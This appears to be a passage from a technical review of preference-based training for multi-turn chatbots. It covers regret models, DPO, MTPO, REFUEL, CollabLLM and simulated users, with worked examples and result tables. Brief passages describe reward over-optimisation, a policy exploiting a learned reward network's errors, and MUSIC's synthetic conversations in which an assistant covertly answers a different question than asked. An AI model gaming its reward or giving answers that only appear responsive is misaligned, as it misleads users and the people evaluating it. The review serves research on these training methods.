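Knox and colleagues tested the models on the preferences of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each square had a small cost that depended on its surface and on any coin or roadblock there. After some practice, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. Knox and colleagues discarded the data of people who had misunderstood the task and kept 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

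They measured fit by cross-entropy loss on held-out preferences, where guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better. The summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 54% and 57%. The regret model fits better but still leaves most of the variation in the choices unexplained. In a more direct test, they looked at pairs of segments with the same difference in summed reward and found that people still tended to favour the segment that improved the van's position more.

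The regret model's better fit also helped with learning. With about 20 to 90 preferences, reward functions fitted under it produced near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under the summed-reward model. With 180 or more, reward functions from both models always did. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs solely to help the summed-reward model, and without those pairs it led to driving worse than random moves.

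Two features of the study limit what it implies for language models. Participants knew the exact dollar reward of every event, which chatbot raters never do. The van also always went where it was steered, so the study could not show whether people discount luck, which matters for chatbots because a user's reply depends partly on luck.

### When mistaking an advantage for a reward does no harm

If people judge by regret, developers who assume they judge by summed rewards have been fitting the wrong quantity for years, yet have had good results. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. These developers learn an approximation of the optimal advantage function, A*, and using A* as a reward is harmless if its highest value in every state is exactly 0. Later steps then cannot increase the total,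 so the discount factor has no effect and the action with the highest score is already the best. Planning with a Q-function wastes computation but leads to the same policy. In small simulated grid worlds, Q-learning even learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true rewards, because an advantage already includes the long-term effects of an action, which the learner would otherwise have to work out from later rewards.

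The condition is fragile because the same human comparisons are compatible with different zero points for the scores. Suppose the learned score is A* + c for some constant c. For the ambiguous request, asking takes two messages and totals 2c, while answering at once totals c − 0.28, so the chatbot wrongly answers at once if c is below −0.28. For the clear request, answering totals c and asking totals 2c − 0.1, so the chatbot asks needlessly if c is above 0.1.

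Knox and colleagues found the same effect in 1,080 simulated runs. If any loop, meaning a path that returns to its starting state, had a positive total score, the planned policy never finished the task. If every loop had a negative total, the policy finished as soon as it could. Planning with the scores performed differently from choosing the highest-scoring action in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the difference was in the direction expected from the loop totals, and planning did better when the bias suited the task. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of each game moved the highest scores closer to 0 but did not remove the bias.

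This analysis also changes the interpretation of the one-step recipe behind ChatGPT, but not its code. Under the usual interpretation, the reward model's score is a reward for a single message, so there is no justification for ignoring later turns. If raters judge by regret, the score is an advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring message is the right policy for the whole conversation.

That account depends on raters looking ahead. Such raters would have favoured clarifying questions, so the early answers in *ClarifyMT-Bench* would be evidence against the regret model if raters had caused them.

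### Feedback that depends on what the learner usually does

The regret model compares a choice with optimal behaviour. People who train an animal may instead compare its actions with its usual behaviour, as *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found in an online experiment. Participants taught a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, rating each step from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise). In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route.

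The first step of that route received an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 from those whose dog had behaved acceptably, and −10.8 from those whose dog had behaved well. People praised or punished the same action depending on the dog's past. Reading their feedback as an advantage over the current policy explains why they praised the dog that improved. It explains the other two groups less well, because the dog that had behaved acceptably was repeating itself and should get about zero, yet people punished it at least as severely as the dog that had got worse.

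MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and called it Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. After each action it changes the policy's parameters by

learning rate × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

where f is the person's feedback and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more probable. An actor-critic method would put the critic's estimate of the advantage in place of f, so in COACH the person replaces the critic. Feedback should fade as the learner improves. While the chatbot from the example asks 30% of the time, asking has an advantage of about +0.2, and once it asks 90% of the time, the advantage is about +0.03. This differs from TAMER, which assumes that feedback does not depend on the learner's current behaviour.

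MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later applied COACH's update rule with feedback of −1, 0 or 1, which gives the direction of each update but not the size of the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proved that a variant of COACH converges if the feedback equals the current policy's advantage.

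For a language model, this kind of feedback would go out of date. A message that users praised because it improved on an old chatbot might be worse than what its successor usually writes, so a developer could not safely reuse old ratings. Comparisons are less affected because when a rater compares two messages in the same conversation, the V in both advantages is the same and cancels out. The judgment still depends on how well the rater expects the chatbot to continue.

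### Learning a Q-function without a reward model

If human judgments already contain information about the future, a separate reward model may be unnecessary. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, removed it while keeping the assumption of summed rewards. They solved the Bellman equation for the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

For a given policy, every Q-function implies exactly one reward function. Hejna and Sadigh put this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusted Q until it explained people's choices. They trained V towards the value of the better recorded actions, using the same expectile loss as ILQL. Because preferences don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, they also penalized large implied rewards. Without this penalty, the score on one simulated locomotion task fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

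Hejna and Sadigh compared Inverse Preference Learning with the same Q-learning algorithm plus an ordinary reward model, using human preferences on eight simulated robot tasks. Inverse Preference Learning scored higher on two tasks, came within 4% on four, and scored clearly lower on two, one of them by 74.5 to 103.0. Its results varied less between training runs. On this evidence, a developer can drop the reward network with little loss in performance, but would still need Bellman backups, which are difficult to stabilise.

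### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, dropped the Q-function too, by switching to the regret model. Their starting point is the soft policy rule, which gives an action the probability e^(A/α), with α in place of β. Taking logarithms gives

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

The log-probabilities of the optimal policy are therefore its advantages, up to the factor α. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) gives each segment the score

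score = α Σ γ^t log π(a_t | s_t)

where t numbers the steps of the segment, and minimises

loss = −log σ( score of preferred segment − score of rejected segment )

This is the reward-model loss from ordinary RLHF with the policy's log-probabilities in place of the rewards. Training needs no critic, Bellman backups or new interactions. With only two openings and α = 1, a rater's preference for the clarifying question contributes a loss of −log π(ask). This loss is 1.20 when the chatbot asks 30% of the time and 0.11 when it asks 90% of the time. Unlike with rewards, the same constant can't be added to every log-probability, because the probabilities would no longer add up to one.

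Hejna and colleagues proved that CPL finds the optimal policy if people follow the regret model and preference data is unlimited. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, and some of them make actions that are not in the data likely. The practical version therefore multiplies the rejected segment's score by a number between 0 and 1, which favours policies that keep recorded actions probable.

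The main experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks and segments of 64 steps. The baseline learned a reward model and then a Q-function. Given numerical descriptions of the scene and few comparisons per segment, CPL did better than the baseline on five of the six tasks. With camera images, it did better on four tasks when there were many comparisons per segment, and the two methods did about equally well when there were few. CPL trained 1.6 times as fast as the baseline and had 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. Hejna and colleagues generated the preferences from the regret of an expert policy, so these results show that the algorithm works if its assumption holds, but they don't test whether people judge by regret.

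They also used human preferences for two simulated walking robots, with 100 judgments for the data sets that include expert behaviour and 500 for the others. They trained a model to predict these judgments for whole segments, then used it to label many more pairs. Preference Transformer, the third method in the table, first learns a reward model that takes the history of a segment as input, and then applies Q-learning.

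| Data set | CPL | Simple reward model and Q-learning | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, with expert data | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Walker, without expert data | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| Hopper, with expert data | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Hopper, without expert data | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

CPL won clearly on one data set and lost badly on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preferences in the second set do not follow regret, because a single person supplied them using rules planned in advance. If so, the data set reveals little about how people judge spontaneously, but it shows how badly CPL can perform when its assumption fails.

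*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a version of the method that measures the advantage against a reference policy, as α log(π*/π_ref). When the segments being compared are single actions from the same state, the loss for this version is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss.

### Why the logits form a Q-function

DPO originally treated a whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues derived the same loss for individual tokens, starting from summed rewards instead of regret. A language model outputs a number called a logit for every possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. The soft policy rule does the same with Q/β, where β is again the penalty weight, and its rescaling term is V:

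V(s) = β log Σ e^( Q(s, a) / β )

Any language model's logits, multiplied by β, are therefore the Q-values of a policy that is optimal for some reward, whether or not the model was trained on preferences. Training on preferences has to find the Q-function whose implied rewards match people's choices.

With the penalty included and γ = 1, the Bellman equation within a response is

Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t | s_t) + V(s_t+1)

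Solving for the reward, and replacing Q(s_t, a_t) with V(s_t) + β log π(a_t | s_t), gives

r(s_t, a_t) = β log( π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ) + V(s_t) − V(s_t+1)

The values cancel when these rewards are added up along the text. If V runs through 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and finally 0, the differences are −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and their sum is 0.5, the value at the start. In general,

sum of rewards = Σ β log( π / π_ref ) + V(s_0)

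Two responses to the same prompt share the starting value V(s_0), so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( Σ β log(π / π_ref) for the preferred response − Σ β log(π / π_ref) for the rejected one )

DPO therefore fits a soft Q-function without any Bellman backups. Training determines only the advantages, because adding the same number to every logit in a state changes Q and V but not the policy. So we can't tell from the logits how well a response will turn out overall.

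Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs of this in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model after training it to summarise Reddit posts. In a summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratio β log(π/π_ref) fell at the false words and hardly changed elsewhere, although the training data contained only judgments of whole summaries. This suggests that DPO can assign credit to individual tokens, but the evidence consists of selected examples.

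If log-probabilities are advantages, searching for the most probable continuation amounts to searching with a value function. In a second test, keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-chosen ones by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse, which Rafailov and colleagues take as a sign of over-optimising the reward. Both tests are from 2024 and used a small model that writes one response at a time.

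### What a user's reply leaves behind

The values cancel only because a token fully determines the next state. A user's reply is uncertain, so at that point the average E[V(s′)] takes the place of V(s′), as in Hejna and Sadigh's expression for the reward. The sum over a conversation becomes

sum of rewards = Σ β log( π / π_ref ) + V(s_0) + Σ ( V(s′) − E[V(s′)] )

The first sum covers the chatbot's tokens. The last sum has a term for each user reply, which measures how much better or worse the conversation's prospects are after the reply than expected. DPO has no such term, so applying its loss to whole conversations credits or blames the chatbot for chance variation in the user's replies.

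Suppose the chatbot has only one way to answer after each possible reply, so its only decision is whether to ask. A helpful reply raises the expected rating from 0.78 to 0.9, which is luck of +0.12, and an unhelpful one lowers it to 0.3, which is luck of −0.48. The conversation with the helpful reply is rated 0.4 higher than a direct answer, which gets 0.5. DPO attributes that whole margin to the question, although the question accounts for only 0.28 of it.

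Luck averages out to zero over many replies, but more data would not solve the problem, because a comparison records only which conversation won, not by how much. If a helpful reply in the example instead led to a rating of 0.6 and an unhelpful one to 0, asking would be worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, less than the 0.5 for answering directly. But if raters always chose the conversation that ended better, the one with the question would still win 80% of the time. Minimizing the loss would then wrongly train the chatbot to ask, however large the data set.

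Raters who follow the full regret model would prevent this. They would judge the question by its expected outcome and give it the same credit whatever the user happened to reply. CPL assumes that raters do this, which is why its proof covers environments with randomness. Its loss is therefore correct for conversations if raters judge decisions this way, but judging them by their actual outcomes would bias it.

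With tools, whether the values cancel depends on how predictable the tool is. A calculator always returns the same result for the same input, so the values cancel as they do within a response. A live website may change between visits, and those changes are a matter of luck, like a user's mood.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed extending DPO to multi-turn conversations and web-browsing agents but tested neither. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) argues that the DPO loss is ill-suited to multiple turns and derives a replacement, DMPO. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists two more methods, SDPO, which concentrates on the key segments of an interaction, and HPL, which groups actions into meaningful units to assign credit better. Shorter segments include fewer user replies that could sway a comparison by luck, but any reply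 within a segment still can. The surest way to exclude this luck is to compare two messages that follow exactly the same history and to stop before the user answers. The rater then has to imagine the rest of the conversation, so the comparison again depends on human foresight.

### Which model fits people who rate chatbots

An experiment could separate the two models by keeping the chatbot's messages fixed and varying the user's. Raters would compare a conversation that opens with a clarifying question to one that opens with a direct answer. Half of the raters would see the user give a helpful reply to the question, and half would see an unhelpful one, each followed by the best answer the chatbot could then give. Suppose a difference of 0.1 in the final rating corresponds to one unit on the Bradley–Terry scale. If people judge outcomes, the conversation with the question should be preferred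 by 98% of raters who see the helpful reply and 12% of those who see the unhelpful one. If people judge decisions, 94% of both groups should prefer it.

Testing for foresight requires a different setup, in which the conversation stops before the user replies. Some raters would be told that users of this kind answer such questions helpfully 80% of the time, and others would be told 30%. The question is worth more than the direct answer in the first case and slightly less in the second. Far-sighted raters should therefore prefer the question when told 80% and the direct answer when told 30%, while raters who judge only the text they see should have the same preference in both cases. If raters look ahead only when they are given these probabilities, the instructions matter as much as the algorithm. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) pursues this possibility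 by treating how people judge as something designers can influence. It also notes that the summed-reward model remains attractive because learning a reward with it is simpler.

Researchers could test whether raters judge a chatbot's messages against its usual behaviour, as the dog trainers seemed to. They would need ratings of single messages, because the standard cancels out when raters compare two messages. Raters could read either several good or several poor conversations by the same chatbot, then all score the same message. If the scores depended on the earlier conversations, that would support COACH's assumption.

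To fit the models to ordinary rating data, researchers would need an estimate of each message's value that does not come from the raters being tested. They could get one by continuing each conversation many times with real users and averaging the final ratings. They could then check which model better predicts new comparisons, as Knox and colleagues did for the van. In 2023, Hejna and colleagues knew of no data set of preferences over multi-turn conversations with a language model. Even a large set of such comparisons would not be enough without the repeated continuations, because researchers cannot tell from a single ending how much of the result was luck.

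## Comparing whole conversations

Raters who can't foresee how a conversation will continue could judge it after it ends. Lang and colleagues propose that people compare two complete interactions and that the algorithm work out what each message contributed. Their example is a seller who opens with a price that seems too high. Suppose a car dealer who asks for $12,000 usually sells at $10,500, while one who asks for $10,000 usually sells at $9,300. Raters who want a good price for the dealer but see only the opening offers may pick the lower one, because the higher one could drive the buyer away. Raters who read both negotiations to the end know that the buyer stayed.

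How good the opening is also depends on what the dealer does later. Asking for $12,000 is a good move if the dealer then bargains well, but a bad one if the dealer refuses to lower the price. A rating of the opening alone can therefore become wrong when training changes the rest of the policy.

### A policy that no other is preferred to

Lang and colleagues built Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) on this idea in 2024. The algorithm uses pairs of conversations that start with the same prompt. The final state of each conversation contains the whole dialogue. A preference model P(x ≻ x′) gives the probability that raters prefer final state x to final state x′. Averaging P(x ≻ x′) over the conversations that two policies produce gives P(π ≻ π′), the probability that raters prefer a conversation by π to one by π′.

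Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this model does not have to give each conversation a score. This matters when preferences form a cycle. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a lesson with an experiment to a lecture, 60% prefer a lecture to a quiz, and 60% prefer a quiz to an experiment. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, and every type of lesson loses to one of the others. But a teacher who uses each type a third of the time wins half of the comparisons against any single type.

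MTPO looks for a policy of this kind:

π* = the policy that maximises its lowest P(π ≻ π′) over all rivals π′

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Since both sides can choose from the same policies, π* wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival, so no other policy is preferred to it. In practice, MTPO also penalises distance from the reference policy, as ordinary RLHF does:

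P_α(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − α KL(π ‖ π_ref) + α KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

The equilibrium then holds for the penalised preference P_α, and Lang and colleagues prove that there is exactly one.

### A Q-function that depends on a rival

A preference says nothing about how good a policy is on its own, so the Q-function in MTPO has to refer to a second policy:

Q(s, a; π, π′) = E[ P(final state ≻ π′) − α · (sum of KL penalties from this step on) ]

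The expectation covers everything that may happen after the system takes action a in state s and then follows π. Conversations under the rival policy π′ start from the first message and may never reach s. For example, if a dealer has insulted a buyer, an apology may be the best reply available, but its Q-value stays low because the rival's conversations need not contain an insult. Comparing two replies to the insulted buyer would not reveal this disadvantage, because both replies come after the insult.

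In the clarifying-question example, suppose again that a difference of 0.1 in the final rating corresponds to one unit on the Bradley–Terry scale. Against a rival that always answers directly and gets 0.5, a conversation that opens with the question wins with probability

0.8 × σ(4) + 0.2 × σ(−2) = 0.81

A direct answer beats this rival half the time. If the rival asks 30% of the time and answers directly otherwise, the Q-values are 0.72 for asking and 0.41 for answering. Changing the rival changes both Q-values, but in this example their difference stays at 0.31.

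MTPO uses the current policy as its own rival, which researchers call self-play. Each update has the form

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s)^(αη) · π(a | s)^(1−αη) · e^(η Q(s, a; π, π))

where η is the learning rate and ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The last factor favours actions that lead to wins against the current policy, and the other two keep the new policy close to the current one and to the reference. If the chatbot starts at the reference policy and asks 30% of the time, one update with η = 2 raises this to 44%. With α = 0.1, repeated updates settle at about 90%.

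Each update changes the probabilities in one state at a time, although the goal concerns whole conversations. Lang and colleagues justify updating state by state with a lemma that expresses the difference between two policies' chances of winning as a sum of differences in individual states. They prove that the policy's distance from the equilibrium, measured by KL divergence, shrinks at least as fast as 1/t after t updates, if η falls over time. The result applies to the latest policy, not just to an average of all policies so far. The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and exact Q-values, neither of which is possible for a language model.

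A variant, MTPO-τ, replaces the current policy on both sides of the comparison with a mixture of the current and reference policies, and converges to the same equilibrium. Lang and colleagues suspect it learns better in practice because a nearly deterministic policy produces two almost identical conversations, and comparing them gives little training signal.

### The same training with a fixed reward model

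Lang and colleagues also derive a multi-turn version of RLHF that can be compared directly with MTPO. This version fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to the same kind of comparisons, scores each final state, and uses the same update as MTPO with that score in place of the probability of winning. Both methods collect people's judgments before training and keep the network that predicts them fixed. In MTPO, however, the standard of comparison rises as the policy improves, so a conversation that easily beat the original model earns less credit once the current policy does equally well.

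The two methods can also learn different behaviour, even with perfect models of human judgment. In the earlier example of an unlucky question, asking usually led to a slightly better result than answering directly but had a lower average rating, 0.48 against 0.5. With an accurate reward model, multi-turn RLHF therefore learns to answer directly. But people would prefer the conversation with the question in about 59% of comparisons, on the same scale as before, so MTPO learns to ask. MTPO maximises how often people are happier with the result and ignores how unhappy the rest are. That may be acceptable for a tutor, but it's poor for medical advice, where a rare bad outcome can outweigh many small improvements.

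For language models, Lang and colleagues implement MTPO as an actor-critic method. The current policy produces two conversations for each prompt, and the preference model compares them. The critic outputs one value per turn, whereas critics in ordinary RLHF output one per token. Using one value per turn matches the theory, which treats each message as a single action, but it gives every token in a message the same credit. The implementation leaves out the part of the update that keeps each policy close to the previous one and relies on the reference policy for stability.

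### A teacher and a student

Lang and colleagues created Education Dialogue to test MTPO on a task with no obvious reward. Gemini Ultra, a Google language model, wrote conversations in which a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis or the Cold War. Each student prefers a certain way of learning, such as hands-on activities, and may become rude or anxious if taught another way. The teacher doesn't know this preference at the start, so learning it early can improve the rest of the lesson. Lang and colleagues then trained one small T5 model to play the teacher and another to play the student.

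Gemini, rather than people, supplied the preferences. It compared pairs of complete lessons and was instructed to favour clear, enthusiastic teaching and students who feel comfortable asking questions. For the single-turn baseline, Gemini saw a dialogue and two possible teacher replies, and was explicitly instructed to look ahead and choose the reply that would lead to a better interaction.

The table shows how often the judge preferred the first method's lessons. Flan-T5, a smaller model, judged a separate, broader set of comparisons.

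| Comparison | Gemini, 770M-parameter teacher | Gemini, 3B-parameter teacher | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTPO-τ over single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% | 64.6% |
| MTPO-τ over multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% | 58.8% |
| Multi-turn RLHF over single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% | 60.1% |

MTPO-τ's reported 95.1% win rate over single-turn RLHF may contain a small error, because the same table in the paper has single-turn RLHF winning 6.9% of those comparisons, which would leave 93.1%. The choice of judge matters more. Flan-T5 ranked the three methods in the same order as Gemini but gave MTPO-τ smaller leads over the other two. Gemini had also supplied the training preferences, so its ratings measure how well each method learned to match the preferences it was trained on. Lang and colleagues accept this, since their stated goal was agreement with Gemini, but the experiment therefore can't show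 whether a human student would prefer these lessons or learn more from them.

The results with the smaller teacher also suggest that self-play contributed more to the gain than using whole conversations. Moving from single-turn to multi-turn RLHF won only 54.8% of comparisons, while replacing the fixed reward with self-play won 71.2%. With the larger teacher, both changes helped a great deal.

Another baseline tests whether raters go wrong because they can't see what follows. Lang and colleagues continued the lesson after each of the two replies and had the judge compare the finished versions, so the labels reflected actual continuations instead of guesses. Single-turn RLHF trained on these labels won only 48.5% of its comparisons with the version trained on guesses, which is a tie given the variation between training runs. The judge's poor foresight therefore can't explain much of single-turn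 RLHF's weakness. Lang and colleagues offer two explanations that fit better: the labels describe how the old policy would have continued, so they go out of date during training, and they compare only replies within the same conversation.

### Selling a car

The Car Dealer task from the LMRL-Gym benchmarks has a known reward, the sale price, so researchers can check how much is lost by learning from comparisons. Lang and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to play the dealer against a simulated customer, and used the Bradley–Terry model to generate preferences from the sale prices.

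| Feedback during training | Method | Average sale price |
|---|---|---|
| True price | Reinforcement learning | 58.4 |
| True preference probabilities | MTPO | 57.1 |
| Reward model fitted to preference data | Multi-turn RLHF | 53.2 |
| Preference model fitted to preference data | MTPO | 58.6 |

The averages come from five training runs, with margins of 0.2 to 0.3. MTPO trained on preference data did as well as reinforcement learning trained on the true price. Multi-turn RLHF did clearly worse, even though the Bradley–Terry assumption was exactly true. Lang and colleagues suggest that the preference model generalises better than the reward model.

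MTPO did better by 1.5 with a learned preference model than with the true probabilities that this model was supposed to imitate. Better feedback can't explain this, so some other feature of training must, and that feature could also account for part of the 5.4 difference between MTPO and multi-turn RLHF. Lang and colleagues report only final prices, so we can't tell whether the dealer learned to open high. They describe their work as a proof of concept, limited by small models and artificial environments.

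### Two continuations from the same point

MTPO still needs a critic. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) removes the critic with an algorithm called REFUEL. The current model holds a conversation with a simulated user. The algorithm then picks one of the turns at random, has the model write a different message there, and lets the conversation run to the end again. A reward model scores both complete conversations. They share everything up to the chosen turn, so the difference between their scores is, on average, the difference between the Q-values of the two messages.

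As in DPO, the log-probabilities of the policy take the place of a separate Q-function. If a and a′ are the two messages and π_t is the current policy, REFUEL minimises

( (1/η) · [ log( π(a | s) / π_t(a | s) ) − log( π(a′ | s) / π_t(a′ | s) ) ] − [ r(ending after a) − r(ending after a′) ] )²

This loss avoids the problem that a user's luck causes for DPO. In the example of the unlucky question, asking ends 0.1 above the direct answer in 80% of cases and 0.5 below it in 20%. Squared error is lowest at the average, which is −0.02, so REFUEL correctly learns to answer directly. However, the reward model has to get the size of each difference right, and people's comparisons directly record only its direction.

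REFUEL also addresses a problem that Gao and colleagues call covariate shift. Single-turn RLHF is often applied to dialogue by taking recorded conversations and training only the last message. The model then learns to continue conversations that another model began, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. REFUEL instead trains on conversations that the current model has produced, so the earlier turns change as the model changes. Gao and colleagues prove that if the regression errors are small, REFUEL finds a policy nearly as good as any policy whose conversations the training data cover.

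They tested REFUEL on Llama-3-8B, with the larger Llama-3.1-70B playing the user in conversations of up to five turns. GPT-4 compared the results with those of the model before this training on 500 prompts. Several versions of REBEL, the single-turn method REFUEL builds on, served as baselines.

| Win rate against the untrained model (%) | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
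| REFUEL, after two rounds | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| REBEL, last turn only, own conversations | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 |
| REBEL, all turns, recorded beginnings | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no extra training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 |

Among the trained 8B models, REFUEL did best from the third turn on. The two versions of REBEL, each missing one of REFUEL's components, trailed it by several points at turns 3 and 4. Gao and colleagues emphasise that REFUEL overtook a model almost nine times its size at turns 4 and 5. The larger model still won more often on average, though, and with 500 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so leads of 3 to 4 points are suggestive at best.

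An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the scores for this training, and no person took part. The method would be hard to use with people because it needs the same user to react to different replies at the same point in a conversation. Unlike a person, a simulated user can return to the third message and react to a new reply without remembering the first one.

### Scoring a reply by simulating the rest

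Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, make simulation the basis of the reward itself. To score a reply, their method simulates several continuations of the conversation, rates each one and takes the average. Like the simulated users in the work on clarifying questions, this estimates a Q-value by sampling, but it applies to any kind of reply. The rating of a conversation is

task success − min( λ · number of tokens, 1 ) + score from a language-model judge

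Task success compares the final document, program or answer with a reference solution. The middle term penalizes text that the user has to read and write, weighted by λ. The judge scores how interactive the conversation was, from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini simulates a user who has a goal but doesn't state it fully. Simulating every conversation to the end would take a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues simulate only a few turns ahead and recommend two as a compromise between quality and compute.

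One of their examples shows why looking ahead changes the score. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes code that removes punctuation and common words, without asking whether the user wants this. CollabLLM first asks which tokenizer the user wants and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but the questions scored higher when the rest of the conversation was simulated, because they led to a correct program.

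Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on these scores with several algorithms, including PPO and DPO. The best versions raised the share of correct programs from 9.3% to 14.0% and of correct maths answers from 11.0% to 16.5%. Without this training, the model scored 11.0% on programs and 12.5% on maths when prompted to ask questions. The gains start from a low base, and the tests used the same kind of simulated user as the training.

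CollabLLM's tendency to ask questions carried over to a different task. On a set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it also answered fewer of the clear questions directly, 72% compared with 90%. Training had made the model more willing to ask in general, but only partly better at recognising when a question was worth asking.

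Unlike Lang, Gao and their colleagues, Wu and colleagues also tested their model with people. They recruited 201 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each worked for at least eight turns with the untrained model, the prompted model or CollabLLM, without knowing which. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and participants spent 10.4% less time than with the untrained model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. They rated the quality of their documents at 8.50 out of 10 on average.

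With CollabLLM, 56.9% of participants gave their document at least 9 points, compared with 39.3% with the untrained model. These percentages are consistent with groups of about 60 people, which would make the difference roughly twice its standard error. The shares who gave at least 8 points were nearly equal, at 91.4% and 88.5%. As the conversation went on, ratings of CollabLLM rose and ratings of the untrained model fell, which would be expected if looking ahead helps most in long interactions. Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked them to repeat information they had already given.

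This is the best evidence for optimising whole conversations, because real users noticed the difference. But the reward came from reference solutions, a token count and a language model, so this evidence doesn't show that human comparisons of whole conversations are a good training signal.

### What one verdict can teach

Comparing two conversations gives only one verdict from which to learn about every message in both. If replacing one message raises a conversation's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, it takes about 400 comparisons for this effect to reach twice its standard error. If raters compare the two messages directly and 70% prefer the better one, 25 comparisons are enough. However, raters are then answering an easier question than which message leads to the better conversation, and they would choose the wrong opening offer for the seller.

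Each verdict on long conversations also takes more work, because the rater has twice as much to read and may have to weigh a better beginning in one conversation against a better ending in the other. MTPO and multi-turn RLHF train a model to predict verdicts so that people don't have to give every one. The critic then helps spread the credit across turns, and REFUEL removes the noise from everything before the chosen turn. But all these methods depend on a network that can evaluate long conversations, and reinforcement learning may exploit its errors.

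The usual training data prepare such a network poorly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, point out that most public preference data contain either single exchanges or conversations that differ only in the last message. A reward model trained on them rarely has to detect that an assistant contradicted itself three turns earlier. *MUSIC* instead generates pairs of simulated conversations that start the same way and then differ throughout. In one, the assistant answers the user normally. In the other, it answers a slightly different question at every turn without revealing it, so its replies sound competent but don't address what the user asked.

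Li and colleagues added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B. They used it to choose among two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the resulting conversations better than those selected by a reward model trained without the added pairs, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. With the added pairs, accuracy on RewardBench, which tests mainly single exchanges, also rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

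This shows that the standard data leave something out, but it's weak evidence that reward models can judge strategy. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the added pairs, played the user in the test and judged the outcome, so the reward model may have learned Gemini's preferences. The conversations were also short, limited to 2,048 tokens in training. Most importantly, the worse conversation in each added pair is worse at every turn. A network can learn to recognise the worse conversation without seeing a message that looks bad but turns out well, such as the dealer's high opening price. To learn about such messages, it would need pairs in which the conversation that starts worse ends better.

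### Simulated users and real ones

All the multi-turn methods above train against simulated users, so a policy that plans ahead learns to anticipate those users' reactions. If a simulated user patiently answers every clarifying question, the policy overestimates the value of asking such questions.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, changing only the simulated user between copies. Two language models scored each complete conversation. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, the most common choice in this field. Another was the same model further trained on real people's messages to chatbots in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Real users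 are less cooperative than a model instructed to play one, and they often leave out information or phrase requests ambiguously.

The test followed the design of the CollabLLM study, with 283 participants and the same kinds of writing tasks. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so its training had made no measurable difference to people. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real users won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the assistant trained with role-play.

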